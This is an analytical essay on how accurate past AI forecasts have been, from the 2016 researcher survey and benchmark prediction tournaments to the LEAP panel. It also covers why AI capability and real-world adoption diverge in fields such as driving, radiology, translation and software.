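Since 2016, researchers have begun to collect forecasts about AI in advance and score them as a set, including the ones nobody remembers, as weather agencies do with theirs. In some years, some forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. The results also seem to suggest that forecasters overestimate how much AI will be used in the world, but hardly anyone has tested this because few of the questions that have come due concern adoption.

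### The 2016 survey and its successors

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. For a few occupations, they estimated when machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both kinds of estimate concern capability, so the forecast for truck driving could come true even if no trucking company bought a driverless truck.

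The survey named nobody to settle the outcomes, so the last column gives judgments, some of them debatable.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Slightly sooner: a program beat top players in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Later: no robot could do it by then |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | About right, or somewhat sooner |
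| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Sooner: 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Sooner: about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Open, and likely to come later |
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 2034 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | More than 20 years sooner, judging by AI's other results in mathematics |
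| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | Open |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2059 | Open, but likely to come decades sooner |

The Go question is harder than it looks because it limits the AI to as many training games as the best human players have played. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey, but Grace and colleagues estimated that it had played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

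Levermore (2023) scored the milestone forecasts in March 2023. The researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had put every milestone closer by the same factor, so as a group they had no large bias in either direction. But they were not very good at telling which milestones would come first, since giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22.

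The count of ten is also open to dispute. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that only two milestones, poker and Atari, had been met by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, a difference small enough to be chance. AI advanced quickly over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, but the jump from two to ten probably also means that Levermore applied a looser standard. Rethink Priorities published a version of the scoring with a note that the judgments were somewhat subjective. Levermore had changed two of them, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. One was on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a DeepMind program reached grandmaster level in 2019, but the milestone required AI to beat the very best players at least half the time.

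Even the forecast dates depend on how analysts combine the researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probabilities for each year and got 2025 for the Atari games. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got late 2033 from the same survey. AI reached the milestone in 2020, so the forecast was five years too late by the first method and nearly fourteen years too late by the second.

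Zhang and colleagues also ran a new survey of 296 researchers, most of whom answered in the autumn of 2019. They asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make the result public, which is a harder standard than feasibility. The dates still moved closer for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, by 29 years for the Putnam contest and 25 for a novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Although the new respondents generally expected faster progress, they gave only even odds for Atari by 2024, and DeepMind published its result about half a year after they answered.

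Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey in the series in October 2023. Its best-known forecasts, of when all tasks and all occupations will be automated, are too far in the future to score.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores can be checked quickly because developers publish new scores every few months. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each benchmark by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

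The biggest surprise came from MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best score was 6.9% when the forecasters started. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, but the actual result for 2022 was 50.3%. Google released the model that achieved this score on the day of the deadline, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasters look much better. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, the forecasters predicted 57% and AI scored about 68%. Both results lay in the far tail of their distributions.

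Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could enter, which may have made some misses look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, which had no such limit, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by then.

AI also did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a model recognises small pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it. This was the only benchmark of robustness, and the result was within the range the forecasters had thought plausible. The shortfall is still notable because robustness to unusual inputs matters more to a driverless car or a hospital than skill at contest problems.

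Forecasters did better in the second round. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the median Steinhardt had forecast a year earlier. The best MMLU score was somewhat above his median but well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result. Sarma and colleagues cite the whole experiment as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated AI on benchmarks, but that description fits the 2022 results much better than the 2023 results.

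Scores like MATH's are hard to extrapolate because a small improvement in a model can cause a large jump. Suppose that every problem takes ten steps and that the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability *s*, its score is

*s*¹⁰

If every problem takes ten independent steps, a model that gets 77% of steps right will solve 7% of problems, and one that gets 93% right will solve 48%. Real problems vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but someone who had seen only scores below 10% could easily have missed how close the models were to scoring much higher.

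### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two of the same benchmarks came up in a larger exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

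These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to the benchmark results AI actually reached:

| Benchmark | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

None of the experts' figures alone is strong evidence that they forecast badly. If the three results were independent, the chance of all three would be about 1 in 43 by the experts' figures and 1 in 740 by the superforecasters'. But the results are not independent, because one better language model raises all three scores, so these odds overstate the evidence against both groups. Both groups also gave a low probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

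Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute researchers also compared them with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: assume that nothing changes, or assume that the current trend continues. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

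The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. The comparison also covers every subject in the tournament, so it is only weak evidence that extrapolating a trend would have worked for AI benchmarks.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. These results fit the idea that people underestimate how long it takes to build and pay for physical equipment, but they are not direct evidence about AI.

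### Forecasts of money, papers and public opinion

The Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 covered more than benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions with clear answers. Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto could check whether the true values fell above the median about as often as below it, as they should if forecasters have no bias. Prieto found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole.

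The direction of the errors varied by category. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could have been due to chance.

Prieto points out that this would fit a world in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects lag behind, but lists several reasons for doubt. Some of the questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release. Share prices are a further problem because they reflect what investors expect, so they can rise long before customers use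 a product, or fall while customers use it more.

The crowd wasn't very accurate either. About 30% of its forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole allowed range. It did worse than Metaculus usually does, despite prize money. Prieto suggests the questions may have been harder than usual.

The survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed is a better test because the same people forecast benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It had 421 participants, most recruited through social media and an AI newsletter.

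| Question | Level when they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
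| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right for two benchmarks, and the only very large miss was on cybersecurity. Epoch AI thinks, based on the reasons participants gave, that some did not extrapolate the trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing alarmingly high scores.

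Participants' revenue forecasts were much too low, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

This result counts against the view that forecasters expect too much of AI outside the laboratory, especially because the participants were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few heavy users can account for much of it, but customers were clearly buying more AI than even enthusiasts had expected.

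Participants who expected human-level machines later than 2030 did about as well as the others, so the participants' accuracy on benchmarks does not show that they are right about 2030. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter. The organisers have repeated the exercise for 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

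### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which produced the forecasts about robotaxis and the Millennium Prize problems, began in the summer of 2025. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute sends them new questions roughly every month and plans to continue for three years. Panelists explain their answers, and the institute repeats some questions to see how views change.

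In one of its first questions, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid one matched reality best. Readers noticed that the institute had reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave the rapid scenario.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10% still will. The share the panelist should expect is

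0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Someone who thought rapid progress was impossible would still have to answer 10% if they expected 10% of the panel to judge it "rapid". The institute chose this odd format, planning to score the forecasts against the panel's later verdict, because nobody can settle objectively whether progress was rapid. It corrected its report in November 2025, but it can't correct the answers, because panelists may have misread the question too. At least one superforecaster said he had.

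The panel's early benchmark forecasts look too low. In late 2025 the institute asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less precise because the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, each worth nearly seven points. Still, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14% would have meant solving only about two.

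The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result until then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the median forecast for December.

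Panelists have also slightly raised their estimates of AI's overall importance. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture is a 9. Among panelists who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

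The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Unlike answers to the scenario question, the answers are probabilities, but they are still about the panel's opinion. The median expert said 80%, and expected agreement in 2050 if it happens.

### Does the pattern hold?

Forecasters have underestimated AI on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, but there are fewer independent cases than studies. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament, and much of the surprise came from the same few language models. Levermore scored the 2016 survey and found little overall bias. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well in 2023, as did the participants in the 2025 survey.

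The people who did well may have learned from earlier surprises, or they may have expected faster progress from the start. The evidence doesn't show which, but either way, not all forecasters underestimate AI. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in 2022, but in 2026 their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

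The evidence that forecasters overestimate real-world developments is much weaker. They overestimated public concern about technology in 2025 and, in the Metaculus tournament, computing power and the number of papers. But their error on economic indicators could have been due to chance, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

None of these indicators measures adoption. The 2016 survey was about what would be feasible, and Steinhardt asked only about test scores. The AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted from its 2022 tournament concerned benchmarks and the Olympiad. The published results of all these exercises appear to include no scored forecast of adoption, and the nearest substitute is revenue.

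This shortage exists because developers publish benchmark scores as soon as they have them, while figures on how people use AI at work are scarce, slow to appear and hard to compare. Epoch AI suspects that its participants did worse at forecasting real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The same lack of data makes it hard for people who write forecasting questions to find sources that will settle the answers.

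LEAP should start to fill the gap. Its experts' median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Its forecast for robotaxis' share of ride-hailing trips looks too high so far, but first comes due at the end of 2027. The first answer to its question about beginners' share of hiring at large technology companies will be for the end of 2026, but even a correct forecast of hiring would not show how much of the work AI had taken over.

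## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasters in the six fields predicted some changes too early and others too late, with errors ranging from about a year to more than half a century. The table lists their main forecasts alongside four features of each field that people often use to explain such errors. A dash means that the forecast made no claim of that kind.

| Field | Main forecast | Error on capability | Error on adoption | Cost of a mistake | Speed of feedback | Approval needed | New equipment needed |
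|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driverless cars by 2017–2021 | Up to 3 years too early for one area; no car can yet drive everywhere | At least 5 years too early | Injury or death | Slow for rare failures | Often | Yes |
| Radiology | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Too early for 2021; close for screening mammograms in 2026 | Advice implied fewer radiologists; their number rose | A missed disease | Months or years | Yes | Little |
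| Translation | Useful in important areas by 1959 | 38 to 65 years too early, depending on quality | – | Usually small | Fast, if someone checks | Rarely | No |
| Software | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | – | At least a year too early for the industry | Usually small, if someone catches it | Minutes | No | No |
| Games and mathematics | Chess by 1967; Go by about 2024; even odds of a Millennium problem by about 2050 | Chess 30 years too early; Go 8 and the Millennium problem 24 years too late | – | Wasted computing time | Seconds to hours | No | No |
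| Weather | Machine learning speeds up parts of the physical model by 2025 | Too cautious, with no date to score | Too cautious, with no date to score | High, but forecasters can overrule a model | Days | No | No |

The four features are little help in predicting when a system will first work. Translation needed no licence and no new machines, and its mistakes were mostly harmless, yet Leon Dostert's forecast was wrong by decades. The features fit better with how quickly systems spread once they worked. People took up machine translation, coding agents and AI weather models quickly, while driverless cars and AI that reads scans have spread more slowly.

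Even that pattern rests on only five fields, since mathematics has hardly any adoption to compare. Adoption has been slowest in driving and radiology, the two fields where a regulator usually has to approve the product. If approval made no difference, those two would still be the slowest one time in ten by chance. They also have the slowest feedback and the most direct harm from mistakes, so we can't tell from these cases which of these features matters most.

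A bad hurricane forecast can kill people, yet weather agencies adopted AI quickly because their specialists can overrule it. This is limited evidence that the speed of adoption may depend on whether a person can stop the AI's mistake before it reaches somebody, rather than on how important the field is.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers do well at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought this was because animals have been evolving to see and move for about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and only seems hard because humans are new to it. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s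 but didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

The paradox has a mixed record as a guide to which abilities AI would acquire late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, well before computers could drive, and no robot could fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by 2022, the year by which AI researchers had given even odds of it happening. But Waymo was carrying the public without drivers five years before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, whereas the paradox implies the opposite order, because far more people can drive than can win Olympiad gold. The paradox supports opposite predictions for radiology. Reading scans takes doctors years to learn, so it should be easy for AI, but it is also a kind of seeing, so it should be hard.

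Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, including the many that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers seldom discuss these tasks because they find them boring or hopeless, and the tasks that remain seem to fit the paradox. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* instead attributes the apparent paradox to people forgetting the results that matched their expectations. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for AI until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

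Narayanan suspects that AI reasoning is often limited by the lack of a way to check answers. In law, for example, no one can give a model instant and accurate verdicts on millions of arguments. This explanation fits the cases better than Moravec's rule, since AI advanced fastest in games, mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. In the same essay, Narayanan called expert-level AI reasoning in scientific research "very much unsolved". His explanation also suggests why that was too cautious, since mathematics does have such checks.

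### Safety and the pace of organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps: inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to adopt them, and diffusion through society. They expect the whole path to take decades even if methods improve very fast, because each step has its own speed limit.

One limit is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health-software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases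 in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had been drawing on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Driving is an example of how safety slows learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive on harder roads, which provide better data. That loop took two decades because no company could safely put cars that drove badly on millions of streets.

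The other limit is how fast people and organisations change. Workers have to learn what a tool does well, and much of what a firm knows is not written down. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) supports this with surveys from Europe and the United States. Within and across countries, workers' use of AI was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage its use.

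Driving and radiology fit the safety limit well, and translation fits it in part, since courts and some agencies still insist on a human translator. Software counts against the claim about organisations, because professional developers took up coding agents so quickly. Health care is harder to classify. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the US Census Bureau's survey for early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, so the sector as a whole isn't behind. But a clinic counts as a user even if it uses AI only to transcribe dictated notes, so the figure doesn't show that doctors have handed over risky decisions.

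### Electric motors and the J-curve

The usual historical parallel is the electric motor. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, which generates electric current, to explain why computers had brought such disappointing gains in productivity. Factories did not get large gains from electricity until about 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

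In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Rebuilding their old plants didn't pay because the plants still worked, according to a passage from David in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In the 1920s many factories gave each machine its own motor and could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electricity saved energy, but that the more important gain was in output per worker and per unit of capital.

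The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues described this kind of history as a general pattern, the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm moves ten workers to redesigning the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the value of the redesign. If the new arrangement later lets 100 workers make 120 units a day, measured productivity ends 20% above where it started.

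Brynjolfsson thinks the United States has now reached the rising part of the curve. He estimates that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, which notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. One good year is weak evidence, and few executives report any effect in their own firms so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

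The J-curve is also hard to use as a forecast. Productivity falls at first both in firms that invest wisely and in firms that waste their money, so a forecaster can't tell from a disappointing start whether gains will follow.

Radiology is the closest match to the factories. In the 2000s, American clinics added software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms but kept their routine unchanged, and they gained little. Sweden's MASAI trial reorganised how mammograms were read and saved radiologists much of that work. Weather is the clearest exception, since AI improved forecasts of storms' paths while the agencies' routines stayed much the same. David himself warned against taking the parallel between computers and dynamos too literally.

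### The work left to people

If AI does only part of a job, the remaining work limits the gain, as in radiology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, apply this idea to knowledge work in general. They divide software development into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for what the team delivers. They argue that AI has shrunk the building part and hardly changed the other two.

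Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Suppose that coding took a share *f* of the work and that AI made it eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same. Output would then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/8)

This equals 1.3 when *f* is about 26%. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so the modest rise in releases is about what one would expect. Lines of code are a poor measure of speed, though, so the match may be partly luck.

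Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that better AI won't remove the parts of the work that people do. They say that when AI can make a decision as well as anyone, that decision stops giving a firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They add that society can choose to keep humans accountable. The accountability argument is convincing where the law already requires human accountability, as in radiology. The rest of their argument is a forecast, and AI has begun to do some of the work they expect people to keep. Anthropic, for example, has Claude check every proposed change to its code.

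So far, AI seems to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that employment of software engineers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Some employers are cutting staff based on forecasts. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

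Cheaper work can also create more demand for workers. If AI makes each worker *a* times as productive, the price falls in proportion, and a 1% fall in price raises demand by about *ε*%, the number of workers changes by a factor of

*a*^(*ε* − 1)

When productivity doubles, employment rises by 41% if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by 29% if it is 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to respond strongly to price. Demand for food responds weakly, which is why farming lost so many workers to machines.

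Growing demand protects a profession only if the additional work still needs its members. Machines made translation almost free and people now translate far more, but translators have not shared in the growth because most of the extra text needs no human. A radiologist still signs nearly every additional scan, which is one reason radiologists have done better than translators.

### Is driving the wrong comparison?

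Many sceptics reason from driverless cars to AI in general. A common objection is that chatbots can spread faster because they need only a browser, while a car has to be built, insured and allowed on the road. Early surveys support this objection. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that people had taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, although at work it had spread only about as fast as the PC.

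The recent figures depend on what each survey counts. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and *Does generative AI save time at work?* use the same national survey of adults under 65. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a poll by a technology trade association. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the government's survey of firms, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares that survey with business measures.

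| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey that regularly use AI | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 | Benaich |
| US adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | 2026 | Wham |
| US adults under 65 who use it | 62% | May 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| US businesses in payment company Ramp's data that pay for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| US workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
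| US firms with 250 or more staff that use AI | 41% | October 2026 | Willison |
| US firms with fewer than 50 staff that use AI | 21–24% | October 2026 | Willison |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | Spring 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| US work hours that it saves | 2.2% | Spring 2026 | St. Louis Fed |

The figures in this table could support very different claims about adoption, depending on the measure. In the survey that found 45% of workers using generative AI, more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using it. But fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half of the people who perform them using it.

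The best-known opposing forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at courts and hospitals, which are among the most cautious. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

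Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That 12% is so far from the 76% in the other survey that the two must have covered different doctors or used different questions.

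The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument against the slow-diffusion view. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, he calls it "cope", an excuse for models that still can't do most jobs. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy straight away, and that an AI with the same abilities could too. Software offers some evidence for Patel's view. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Driverless cars before 2020 and machine translation before the 1990s were also late mainly because they didn't work well enough.

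But capability can't explain every gap. Bank programmers could buy nearly the same models as Anthropic's engineers in the first half of 2026, yet AI wrote a much larger share of the code at Anthropic than elsewhere. Anthropic had early access to newer models, but most of the gap probably comes from habits, old software and rules about who may approve a change.

### Could more general AI remove the obstacles?

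The deepest disagreement is about AI that doesn't exist yet. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project concludes that driverless cars have taken two decades to develop because today's AI needs so much data, not because driving is inherently slow to automate. If AI learned as efficiently as people, it could pick up a firm's unwritten rules the way a new employee does, and nobody would have to adapt it to each workplace. The project expects AI companies, which face few rules and know the tools best, to use AI to build better AI, and then to use that better AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere, including bureaucracy.

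Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI. A model can't shorten a drug trial by redesigning itself, or make a regulator or an insurer trust it. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. *Lab vs. Life* poses the underlying question of whether AI can learn what it needs in the laboratory or only by working in the world.

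The cases give some support both to those who expect AI to transform fields quickly and to those who expect slow change. General models have removed one obstacle in translation, where a single system now handles dozens of languages that once needed their own data and engineers. In radiology, systems that draft a whole report may replace dozens of narrow tools. METR also found signs that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a step towards the self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor say could prove them wrong. Yet the general X-ray tool still had to go through the FDA, and Waymo had to pull its cars off freeways because of roadworks. Effects on employment also seem slow. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest split almost evenly between more and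 fewer.

Driving is therefore a good comparison for AI that acts alone in the physical world, but a poor one for a writing tool whose user reads the result. Driving is also a fair comparison for some software, such as an agent that pays invoices or files court documents with no one checking, because it too must fail very rarely.

### Checks for a forecaster

A forecaster can begin by writing down which stage the forecast is about, because AI may be able to do a task decades before it transforms the field. The forecaster can then ask how much harm a mistake would do and who could catch it in time. If nobody could, the forecaster needs to know the failure rate, which a demonstration won't show.

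It also helps to count the approvals a product needs, because people who picture it on sale tend to forget that each step can fail. If a product needs four independent approvals by a certain date, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Adoption forecasts should start from adoption data, because benchmark scores don't show how fast use is growing. The LEAP experts forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about seven quarters. It will reach roughly 19% by the end of 2030 if it keeps growing at that rate, about 28% a year, but only 12% if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year. The experts' forecast is reasonable, but it assumes that growth will compound.

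Humanoid robots in homes are a useful current test case. Brooks predicts that the hands of robots on sale will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. These are forecasts about capability and safe deployment, though "pathetic" would be hard to score. If a manufacturer predicted that humanoids would do the housework in 1% of American homes by the end of 2030, that would be a forecast about adoption.

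A household robot that drops a plate does little harm, but a heavy one that falls on a child could kill. If a robot injured someone once in every 10,000 days of use, its owner would see an injury about once in 27 years on average, while a fleet of 100,000 would injure about ten people a day. Makers could start by having people help the robots remotely, as Waymo did, but customers would have to accept strangers looking into their homes. Approvals are less of an obstacle, because American law generally lets companies sell household machines without a licence. Regulators can still order a recall after injuries.

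One per cent of American homes is about 1.3 million. If 10,000 homes had a robot that really did the housework at the end of 2027, the number would have to grow about fivefold every year to get there by the end of 2030. If it doubled every year, it would take until the end of 2034. The starting figure of 10,000 is invented and perhaps generous. Brooks may well be too pessimistic about hands, as he was about driverless taxis, and the sudden progress in computer vision is a reason not to treat any skill as permanently hard for AI. A forecaster could still give robot hands a fair chance of matching human ones before 2036 and the manufacturer's 2030 forecast a chance of only a few per cent.
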